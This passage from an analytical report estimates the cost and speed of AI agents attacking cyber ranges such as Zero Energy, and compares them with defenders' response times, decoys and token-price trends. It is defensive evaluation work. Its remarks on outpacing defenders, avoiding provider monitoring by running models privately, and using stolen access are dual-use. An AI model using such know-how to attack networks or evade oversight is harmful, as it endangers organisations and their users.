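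The assumed price affects the human-relative cost more than the difference between the models does. At Claude Fable 5.2's undiscounted list prices, the same attempt would cost $800 to $4,000. With 6 successes in 10, the human-relative cost would then be between 2.3 and 0.45, so the expert might be cheaper. The usual discount for repeated text makes the higher ratios more realistic, but evaluators should publish what they actually paid because the result depends so heavily on price.

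The range is also easier than a well-defended network. AISI notes that its ranges at the time had no active defenders or defensive software and did not penalise agents for setting off alerts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's conclusion that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended" company systems once it had access to the network. The estimate of 20 expert hours presumably applies to the same easy conditions. Stronger defences would raise the cost of an attack for both the human and the AI, but not necessarily by the same factor.

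### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute (AISI) then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The agent has to gain administrative control of the research systems. The network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

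GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Many press reports gave a much shorter time. The Jakarta Post, for example, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives both the shorter and the longer time. The fastest of the 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while half of the runs took 15.4 hours or more. As with the $50 run that found the OpenBSD flaw, nobody could have identified the fastest run in advance, so the median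 is the better guide to what an attacker would pay.

Every completed run succeeded, so the cost per attempt equals the cost per success here. However, the expected cost per success depends on the mean, which a few long runs could push well above the median of $168. Twelve successes in 12 runs also show only that the model's true success rate is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, and with an average cost of $168 per attempt, each success would cost about $215. For GPT-5.6 Sol, only a lower bound is possible.

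Both models cost $10 to $11 per hour of running time at the median, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper than GPT-6 Astra almost entirely because it finished sooner. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. That is within the 100 million tokens AISI had allowed on earlier ranges.

AISI's caveats mostly suggest that a real attack of this kind would be harder. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions of the models. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could work for 15 hours without someone noticing and stopping it. A router error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they could skip part of the break-in, although they still had no passwords.

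The network was simpler than most, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

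Other omissions could make the test underestimate attackers. AISI says that better agent software, a larger budget or a human guide might improve the results, and The Jakarta Post quotes it as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That description applies to what the models can do. A real attack could cost less than the $168 with better software, or more if it had to get past defenders and safeguards.

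Zero Energy has no human reference. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range, but that is a different job from breaking into it. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. This suggests that the task was hard for experts, but the review was not a measured attempt at an attack. At $150 an hour, a person would have to finish in about 67 minutes to match the $168. The human-relative cost would be 36 if an expert needed 40 hours, and 357 if a team needed 400.

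### What the missing human times hide

This break-even calculation can be used whenever the AI's cost is known but the human cost is not. Dividing the AI's cost per success by an expert's hourly rate gives the time in which the expert would have to succeed to be cheaper. The comparison requires only a judgement about whether an expert could beat that time, not an estimate of how long they would take.

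AI is almost certainly cheaper than an expert on Zero Energy, probably by a wide margin, because hardly anyone could break into such a network in an hour. The comparison is much harder to judge for the smart-contract scan, at 12 hours per flaw, and the OpenBSD search, at 133 hours. The cost of those two tasks includes a great many failed attempts, and an experienced person might have known where to look.

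The collection is also biased towards AI, because it consists mostly of tasks that a model completed. The human would have been far cheaper on the unsolved web challenge and in the incident investigation, for example. When people and agents worked side by side on the university network, the gap in hourly cost was much smaller than expected from the bounties or the lengths of the tests. However, ARTEMIS used models from 2025, and newer ones might widen the gap.

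An evaluator could replace most of these guesses by paying a few experts to attempt the same tasks. Zero Energy would be a good place to start, since it has the most alarming result and the least certain estimate of what human experts would cost.

In the table, "per target scanned" means the cost of searching one contract or one operating system, whether or not the agent found anything. The break-even time assumes $150 an hour. The dollar figures for The Last Ones use an illustrative price of $2.30 per million tokens. The cost per success for *ExploitBench* is an estimate from the published averages.

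| Test and model | Successes | Human reference | Per attempt | Per success | Per target scanned | Break-even time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-contract scan, GPT-5 | 2 in 2,849 contracts | None | $1.22 | $1,738 | $1.22 | 12 hours |
| Web challenges, three 2025 models | 9 of 10 challenges | One tester solved all 10; no times | About $2 on harder ones | Under $1 to $10 | – | 4 minutes or less |
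| OpenBSD search, Mythos Preview | 1 most serious flaw in 1,000 runs | None | Under $20 | Under $20,000 | Under $20,000 | Up to 133 hours |
| *ExploitBench*, Mythos Preview | 18 of 41 flaws | $10,000 bounty | $204 | About $700 | – | 5 hours |
| *ExploitGym*, GPT-5.5 | 120 of 898 tasks | None | $35 | $259 | – | 1.7 hours |
| University network, ARTEMIS | 9 valid flaws | Ten professionals, at about $60 an hour | $18.21 or $59 an hour | – | – | – |
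| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts | About 20 hours (estimated) | $230 | $383 | – | 2.6 hours |
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | About 20 hours (estimated) | $230 | $767 | – | 5.1 hours |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | None | $168 (median) | About $168 | – | 1.1 hours |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | None | $429 (median) | About $429 | – | 2.9 hours |
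| Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | – | No finite estimate | – | – |

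## Speed: clock time, parallel work and the defender's response

Whether defenders can stop an attack depends on how long it takes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy would give a security team that works through the night plenty of time to react, but a company that reads its alerts once a week would find out too late.

Human expert time, the agent's clock time and the defenders' response time all matter here. Response time is how long defenders need to notice and stop an intruder, or to fix the flaw the attack relies on.

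METR (2026) points out that a time horizon describes only human expert time. METR does not publish clock times for agents because they vary greatly with the agent's setup and the company that runs the model. It says agents usually finish sooner than people because they take fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* describes a real break-in where all three times mattered. According to the security company Palo Alto Networks, an attacker used AI to breach a company's network autonomously in under 10 hours, a job that would have taken several people about two weeks. If "several" means three people working eight hours each weekday, the human expert time was about 240 hours, though nobody measured it. The clock time was short enough to fit into one night, and the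 defender's response time was presumably longer than the clock time, since the attack succeeded.

### What clock time consists of

A language model writes one token after another, so longer output takes longer to produce. At each step, the agent also waits for the model to start writing and then for its tools or the target to respond. The total is

clock time = L/r + n(d + w)

Here L is the number of tokens the model writes in sequence, r is its generation speed, n is the number of steps, d is the average delay before the model starts writing, and w is the average wait for tools and targets.

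Only the tokens the model writes count towards L. The median Zero Energy run used 73.1 million tokens, or about 1,300 per second, so most of them must have been text the model read. A token budget is therefore a poor guide to clock time.

Ordinary generation is much slower than that. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports a speed of 52.8 tokens per second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service for selected customers that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on specialised Cerebras chips, at up to 750 tokens per second and up to 14 times the standard speed.

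The table shows a hypothetical agent that takes 1,000 steps and writes 500 tokens per step. At each step, it waits 3 seconds for the model to start and 10 seconds for tools and targets.

| Tokens per second | Writing | Waiting for the model to start | Waiting for tools and targets | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 2.6 hours | 0.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 132 | 1.1 hours | 0.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 4.7 hours |
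| 750 | 0.2 hours | 0.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 3.8 hours |

Writing 14 times as fast reduces the clock time by only about 40%, and even instant writing would leave 3.6 hours of waiting. The middle row corresponds to Anthropic's fast mode, where the agent's owner would pay twice as much for tokens to save a quarter of the time. Anthropic's *Fast mode* explains that the mode mainly increases output speed, not how soon the model starts to write.

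Specialised chips may also shorten the delay before writing, which the table holds constant. They can't make a target's server respond faster or an employee open an email sooner. A better model can reduce every part of the total time, because an agent that needs half as many steps writes less and waits less often.

High speed is also available for open-weight models. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Cerebras ran the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second, 23 times the median speed among companies that offer the model. But to get that speed, an attacker would have to use a provider with chips like those of Cerebras, and the provider could monitor its customers. An attacker who ran the model privately on ordinary hardware would lose most of that speed.

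Generation speed can change even when the model doesn't, so evaluators should publish the number of tokens generated, the number of steps and the time spent waiting. Readers could then recalculate the clock time for faster chips, just as they can use token counts to update a cost.

### AI-assisted teams in the NeuroGrid contest

Few tests time people and AI on the same hacking tasks. The largest is probably NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest that the training company Hack The Box held in November 2025. In total, 958 human teams and 120 AI-agent teams attempted at least one of its 36 challenges. People supervised the agents, so the results apply to people working with AI, not to agents alone.

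Published accounts disagree about whether AI-assisted teams were faster overall. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average but several times faster at the top. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, which compares median solve times, reports that they were 43% faster overall (about 30% less time) and about 4.1 times as fast in the top 5% of each group.

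Both accounts could be right, because a few very slow teams can raise an average while hardly changing the median. TechIntelPro reports that lower-ranked AI teams were sometimes 12.5% slower because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

The average times are hard to interpret because Hack The Box timed only teams that solved a challenge, and a larger share of AI-assisted teams did so. Of the 120 AI-assisted teams, 87 solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the 958 human teams. Suppose AI cuts an expert team's time from two hours to one and allows a novice team to solve a challenge in five hours that it would otherwise have failed. The average time rises from two hours to three, even though AI slowed neither team down.

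The comparison at the top has different problems. Five percent of 120 teams is only six, and Hack The Box selected the groups by final ranking. If the ranking rewarded early solutions, it would have picked out fast teams in both groups. Teams also chose whether to use AI, so the best six might have been unusually fast even without it.

The speed figures also leave out three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved. The best AI-assisted team solved 32 of the 36 challenges, while the best human team solved all of them. The contest is reasonable evidence that skilled people could already work several times faster with the AI of late 2025, but it does not establish how much of the difference in speed AI caused.

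### Buying speed with parallel attempts

An attacker can also save time by running attempts in parallel. If an attempt takes 10 minutes and costs $4, 25 attempts cost $100 whether they run in sequence or in parallel, but running them in parallel cuts the time from more than four hours to about 10 minutes. The 175 attempts needed for a 95% chance of success on Irregular's encryption challenge could likewise finish in about the time of one.

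The total cost is the same only for a fixed number of attempts. Someone who makes one attempt at a time can stop at the first success, while someone who starts a whole batch pays for all of it. If an attacker repeats batches of k attempts until one works, and each attempt costs c, takes time t and succeeds with probability p, then

average cost = kc / (1 − (1 − p)^k)

average clock time = t / (1 − (1 − p)^k)

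With a success rate of 2%, the $4 attempts give these results:

| Attempts at once | Average cost | Average clock time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | 8.3 hours |
| 25 | $252 | 25 minutes |
| 150 | $630 | 11 minutes |

Batches of 25 are about 20 times as fast as single attempts and cost 26% more. Larger batches save only a few more minutes and cost far more.

Parallel runs save time even when every attempt succeeds, because some finish sooner than others. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy cost $50. If all 12 runs spent money at the same rate, an attacker who started them together and stopped them when the first one finished would have paid about $600. That is about three and a half times the median cost of a single run, for about a third of the time.

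Running agents in parallel helps less when each step depends on the one before. METR regards 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or agents could share them. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each fix can reveal a new problem. Scanning thousands of smart contracts is like the math problems, while attacking a network is more like debugging, because access to one machine often determines what the agent can try next. If each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones took 15 minutes and had to wait for the previous one, the attack would take eight hours no matter how many agents took part.

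Most tasks combine work that has to happen in sequence with work that can be done in parallel. If a share s of the work is sequential and k agents divide the rest equally, the job takes s + (1 − s)/k of the time one agent would need. With s at 30%, ten agents finish 2.7 times as fast as one, and a thousand agents only 3.3 times as fast. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that the model can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, but on a task like this nearly all of them would add very little speed. Providers also limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute, so one account may not be able to run that many agents at once.

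Simultaneous attempts at one target are also easier to notice. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm, 25 attempts have a 72% chance of raising at least one, and 150 almost certainly will. A defence that automatically blocks the attacker within seconds would make most of these attempts fail. But if people need an hour to respond, a 10-minute batch will be over before they act.

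### How quickly defenders respond

Security companies track breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine they control to another. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intruders at 29 minutes in 2025, with the fastest case taking 27 seconds. The average was 98 minutes in 2021, according to Business Standard. Salivio (2026) reported in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* that data theft began within four minutes of entry in one intrusion.

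These figures include intruders who did not use AI, so they show how fast defenders already need to respond, not how fast AI works. Models may still struggle at this stage. The Straits Times reports that ten leading models tested by the security company Ensign InfoSecurity all broke into the test system, but at least half had trouble consistently stealing login details and moving between machines.

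Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) describes a long-standing rule of thumb that gives defenders one minute to detect an intruder, 10 to investigate and 60 to fix the problem, for a total of 71 minutes. In 2021, a team that met this target would have finished 27 minutes before the average intruder moved on to other systems, but in 2025 it would have finished 42 minutes after.

Fixing a flaw before anyone exploits it usually takes longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, after the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. Sophos (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, cut its deadline for the highest-risk flaws to three days in June.

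Even three days may be too long. Business Standard quotes an executive at the security company Fortinet who says that attacks often begin 24 to 48 hours after a flaw becomes public. It also cites an analysis by another security company, Qualys, which found that attackers exploited 46 of 52 flaws before organisations finished patching them. In half of the cases, attacks began before the software's developer had disclosed the flaw, so installing a published fix faster could not have prevented the first attacks.

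Defenders can use fast models too. OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast mode to read logs and help prepare fixes when something goes wrong, but they still decide what to deploy. Dave Chismon of the NCSC warns in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that automated defence might struggle to keep up with automated attacks. An attacker who crashes a server by mistake may lose only an attempt, while a hospital that shuts down its own server could interrupt care. The NCSC therefore suggests automating the lowest-risk actions first. This often means giving advice to a person, who needs just as long to decide however fast the chips are.

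### When extra speed changes the outcome

Speed matters most when it makes an attack faster than the defenders' response. Mathur reports that AISI notes a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" an active security team. According to Diario TI, Haigh thinks that attacks like those seen on Zero Energy would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 100 companies need an hour to stop an intruder, 50 need a day and 30 need a week.

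| Duration of the attack | Companies that respond too late |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 30 |
| 15 hours | 80 |
| 5 hours | 80 |
| 30 minutes | 100 |

Shortening the attack from two days to 15 hours puts another 50 companies at risk, but shortening it from 15 hours to 5 adds no more. Real response times vary more smoothly, so the number of companies at risk would change more gradually. Still, a report that a new model is three times as fast as the last one means little until someone compares its clock time with how long defenders take to respond.

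That comparison should start with the first action that defenders could detect. An agent may spend 10 hours developing an exploit on the attacker's own computer and then use it in a minute, which leaves defenders one minute to react. The development time affects whether defenders can install a patch first. If a company takes three days to install a fix, an exploit that takes a week to build arrives too late, while one that takes 10 hours leaves 62 hours to use it. Building the exploit in one hour would add only nine more hours.

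Clock times from current tests may be shorter than an agent would need against active defenders. AISI did not penalise agents on its earlier cyber ranges for actions that would trigger alerts, so the agents had no reason to slow down. An agent trying to stay unnoticed might have to work more slowly or avoid the quickest route.

### Decoys and the cost of haste

A fast agent may also be easier to catch. Defenders can plant decoys, such as a fake password file, that set off an alarm when opened. Legitimate users have no reason to open them. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, describes a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton of how AI models respond to such decoys. The researchers showed 174 snapshots of files and web traffic to 21 models and compared the models' choices with those of 47 human security testers in an earlier study.

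The models chose to attack decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the people. When a model's reasoning identified a trap, the model still attacked it 73% of the time. The models correctly identified real flaws 77.6% of the time, compared with 44% for the people. Decoys reduced people's attacks on real flaws by 22% but had no statistically detectable effect on the models' attacks on them. This suggests that decoys could help defenders notice an AI attacker sooner without keeping it away from the real target.

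The study is weaker evidence about live attacks. hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out that each model answered a single prompt, without tools or memory. Choosing a decoy in a questionnaire also doesn't set off an alarm that ends the attack. The study did not vary speed, so it doesn't establish that haste causes the mistakes. Horizon3 has a commercial interest in the subject, but its chief executive concedes that a capable attacker may recognise the deception.

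Other results suggest that the 78.5% depends heavily on the circumstances. hrbrmstr cites a study by the company Tracebit in which telling AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. *Rouxii* (2026) also found that the effect of decoys depends strongly on whether the agent expects them, but in that study the agents that failed were those that did not expect decoys.

Decoys can also gain time for defenders. The consultancy Booz Allen gave AI attackers two hours in a controlled test and found that its strongest combination of decoys and automated responses reduced their success by more than 95%. Some of the attackers might have succeeded with more time, but a security team that can respond within two hours only needs to delay an attack until then.

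## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

A measured cost per success soon goes out of date, because providers change their prices and newer models need fewer tokens or succeed more often. These three factors determine the cost:

cost per success = (price per token × tokens per attempt) / success rate

In this invented example, each factor improves by a moderate amount:

| | Old model | New model | Reduction in cost |
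|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $1 | 2 times |
| Tokens per attempt | 10 million | 3 million | 3.3 times |
| Success rate | 5% | 10% | 2 times |
| Cost per success | $400 | $30 | 13 times |

The factors multiply, so a success becomes about 13 times cheaper. A 70% fall in token use is realistic, since Xiao and colleagues measured a fall of about that size for successful smart-contract exploits over four generations of Claude.

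The price per token is an average of several rates. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens of new input, $1 for input stored from an earlier step (cached input) and $50 for output. Work that can wait costs half as much, and fast mode costs twice as much. Two evaluators could therefore run the same model on the same task with the same tokens and report costs that differ by a factor of four.

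### Old capabilities get cheaper while new ones cost more

The research group Epoch AI measured how quickly the price per token fell for models that reached a given benchmark score. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. The data run from April 2023 to March 2025, and the fastest falls came in the last year of that period, so Epoch AI was less sure that those would continue.

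These figures cover only the price per token. A model with a tenth of the price per token costs the same to run if it uses ten times as many tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. It finds that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year from April 2024 to November 2025.

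Any company can host open-weight models, which leaves little room for a profit margin, so their prices should follow the underlying costs. On the science questions, the overall price fall of 5.3 times per year breaks down into estimated factors of about 3.2 from better algorithms, 1.4 from cheaper hardware and 1.15 from competition.

The trend is least certain for software engineering, the closest of the three subjects to hacking. Costs there fell by an estimated factor of 4.7 per year, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are also consistent with rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues also excluded cases where the price of an existing model rose. They attributed these increases to cheap providers dropping old models.

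More recent figures also show costs falling, but at widely varying rates. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. That is a fall of only 1.6 to 1.9 times per year, but it tracks market tiers, whose models also improve, rather than a fixed capability. OpenAI states in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that its small model GPT-5.6 Luna matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, a 17-fold fall. OpenAI was advertising the model, so the comparison may be a favourable one.

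Token use can fall quickly too. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level math problems in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million.

Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. This can happen even while the cost of a given capability falls. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as many, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. A warning indicator that tracked the cost of the hardest task each new model can complete could therefore rise while every older capability became cheaper. To detect falling costs, the indicator has to track the same tasks over time.

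Dangerous capabilities usually appear first in the best models, and costs later fell fastest at that level of performance. On the science questions, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest range of scores and only 1.7 per year in the lowest. An attack that costs $10,000 when a model first succeeds at it would cost $500 after about 22 months if the cost fell by a factor of 5 per year, about 16 months at a factor of 10, and 10 to 11 months at a factor of 31.

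### Open-weight models and the price of an attempt

A capability also becomes cheaper when an open-weight model catches up with closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The gap was wider on the cyber range The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

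AISI compared costs on both kinds of test:

| Model | Range attempt with 100 million tokens | Short task that both models in a pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

On the short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per success as well as per attempt, because both models succeeded every time. The ratio may not hold for harder tasks.

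The range figures are prices per attempt, and the cheapest model made the least progress. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* concludes that open models make cyberattacks cheaper and easier to scale. That conclusion is fair for the short tasks, but $1.19 is the price of a complete network attack only if the model can finish one.

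A very low price per attempt makes it hard to rule out a cheap success. At an illustrative price, each Claude Mythos Preview success on this range costs $383, enough for about 320 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model would be cheaper per success if it succeeded even 0.4% of the time, and ten failed attempts can't rule that out. However, a model that keeps stalling at the same point probably lacks some ability, in which case more attempts would not help.

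TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did complete the range in one of ten attempts, so a success costs about ten times as much as an attempt. If an attempt cost $46, as with GLM-5.2, a success would cost $460. That is more than the $383 for Mythos Preview, even though Mythos Preview's attempts cost five times as much. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.25% to 45%, so a success could cost anywhere from about 2 to 400 times the price of an attempt.

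### GPT-6 Astra and the assumption of equal prices

Cost comparisons can also mislead when they ignore differences in token prices. Irregular found that successful runs were cheaper with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it assumed equal token prices. OpenAI charges business customers $10 for input and $50 for output with Astra, 2.5 times Sol's promotional rates of $4 and $20. With the same mix of input and output tokens, a successful run is therefore cheaper with Astra only if it uses more than 60% fewer tokens. Irregular did not publish the token counts needed to check this.

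Tests of general ability suggest the saving in tokens may be smaller than that. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing firm, found that Astra at its highest effort setting cost about 60% more per task than Sol. Since Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as Sol's, it must have used about 36% fewer.

Astra can still cost less per success because it succeeds more often. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, the average success rate rose from 27% with Sol to 59% with Astra. If Astra also used 36% fewer tokens there, its cost per success would be 71% lower than Sol's at equal token prices, but only 27% lower at actual prices. If it used as many tokens as Sol, it would cost 14% more per success at actual prices. Neither model succeeded on Irregular's hardest challenges against real systems, so neither has a finite cost per success there at any token price.

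Even the actual price difference depends on the date. The programmer Simon Willison gives Sol's price as $5 and $30, which would make Astra's tokens only 1.7 to 2 times as expensive. When a promotion on the older model ends, the newer one would look relatively cheaper, though neither model's abilities would have changed.

### Crossing a danger level without a new model

If a government plans to act when an attack costs less than a certain amount, a price cut can take the cost below that level overnight. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, so a job that had cost $100 now cost $20. The model was the same, so evaluators had no new release to prompt another test.

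DeepSeek's prices fell and then rose within a few months. In May, the company made a temporary 75% discount on its V4-Pro model permanent (Zhang, *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*). In August, it raised its prices and introduced peak and off-peak rates. The largest increase was 1,100%, for cached input at peak hours, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026).

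The table estimates what AISI's $1.19 range attempt would cost at each set of prices. With the discount, DeepSeek charged about a third of a cent per million tokens of cached input, 43.5 cents for new input and 87 cents for output. At those prices, a total of $1.19 for 100 million tokens implies that 98% to 99% of them were cached. The last column assumes a 30% success rate for illustration.

| Prices | Cost of an attempt | Cost per success at 30% |
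|---|---|---|
| Before the discount | $4.76 | $16 |
| With the discount | $1.19 | $4 |
| From August, off-peak | $3.40–$4.10 | $11–$14 |
| From August, peak | $6.80–$8.10 | $23–$27 |

If the danger level were $10 per success, the discount would trigger a warning and the August price increase would cancel the warning. That would be a mistake for an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded the files can still run them, and another company may host the model for less than its developer charges.

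Price changes can also overturn a published comparison. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4-Pro in the spring and compared its costs with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Both models scored 32% on CAISI's hacking benchmark. Across seven benchmarks, on tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI used DeepSeek's prices without the discount. At a quarter of those prices, DeepSeek's model would have been cheaper on every benchmark, by 65% to 88%.

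The release of an open-weight model can have the same effect as a price cut. An evaluator who had tested only Opus 4.5 would have recorded $12.50 for a short hacking task that cost 28 cents once DeepSeek V4-Pro was available. Even at DeepSeek's August peak rates, the task would cost about 85 cents to $3.40. The $12.50 figure would still be correct for Opus 4.5, but it would no longer be the lowest price available to an attacker.

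Publishing token counts alongside dollar costs lets readers update the costs when prices change, but only if the counts separate new input, cached input and output. In August, for instance, DeepSeek tripled its peak price for new input and raised its peak price for cached input 12-fold, so readers could not recalculate a cost from a single token total. Gundlach and colleagues urge evaluators to publish both prices and resource use. Dollar costs are still necessary for comparing models, because a token from a large model usually costs more to produce than one from a small model.

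### When the list price is not what an attacker pays

A list price may not reflect what it costs to run a model. A company can charge less than its costs to win customers and raise the price later. DeepSeek's August increase fits that pattern, but the company said it wanted to allocate resources more reasonably and move work to less busy hours (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). For open-weight models, the prices of competing hosts are a useful check, since the hosts are unlikely to all sell at a loss for long.

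AISI and CAISI both calculated costs from developers' list prices, but neither ran the open-weight models through the developers' own services. AISI used other providers and warns that the real costs may differ. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4-Pro on chips in the cloud.

An attacker who runs a model privately pays for hardware by the hour instead of by the token. Suppose a suitable server rents for $25 an hour and an attempt takes 10 hours. Running a single agent would cost $250, far more than DeepSeek's list price, but if 50 agents could share the server without slowing down, each would cost $5. A small group might therefore pay much more per attempt than the list price, while a large operation could pay about the list price or less.

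The list price hardly matters to someone using stolen access. They might pay a thief $50 for a login and then run up thousands of dollars in charges billed to the victim. Their limit is how much the agent can do before the victim or the provider notices, which depends more on tokens and clock time than on dollars.

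## From cheap success to many attacks or many agents

A criminal who wants money has reason to attack a target only if the attack should bring in more than it costs. If a success is worth V dollars to the attacker, the condition is

V > cost per success + all other costs per success

An attacker also has to find suitable targets, rent servers, turn access into money and risk prison, and these can easily determine whether an attack is worthwhile. In Xiao and colleagues' smart-contract scan, the average exploit brought in only $109 more than its tokens cost, so one hour of work by an expert paid $150 an hour would have turned that profit into a loss.

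Herley (2016), a Microsoft researcher, states the condition in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* as an average over all attacks, including failed ones. The paper uses it to argue that most people who neglect security come to no harm because attacking them would lose money. Cheaper attacks could remove that protection.

### How a fall in cost brings in small targets

Small targets usually far outnumber large ones. In this invented example, each class has ten times as many targets as the class above it, and each target is worth a tenth as much.

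| Value to the attacker | Number of targets | Worth attacking at $5,000 per success | Worth attacking at $500 per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| $100,000 | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| $1,000 | 10,000 | No | Yes |
| $100 | 100,000 | No | No |

When the total cost of a success falls from $5,000 to $500, the number of targets worth attacking rises from 1,110 to 11,110. The profit from attacking them all rises only from about $24 million to $34 million, because each new victim yields $500 after costs. Profit would therefore be a poor measure of the change, since it grows by 41% while the number of victims grows tenfold.

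The effect depends on how the targets' values are distributed. If the number of targets worth at least v is proportional to v^(−α), a tenfold fall in cost multiplies the number worth attacking by 10^α. The example has an α of about 1. With an α of 0.5, the number would roughly triple, and with an α of 1.5 it would rise about 32-fold.

Herley separates attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. The cost of a scalable attack, such as sending everyone the same fraudulent email, barely rises when the number of recipients doubles. The cost of a targeted attack rises in proportion, because someone has to work on each victim. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), argues that targeted attackers have to ignore nearly everyone. They reach far fewer people than scalable attackers do, so they need victims of above-average value,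 and fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth.

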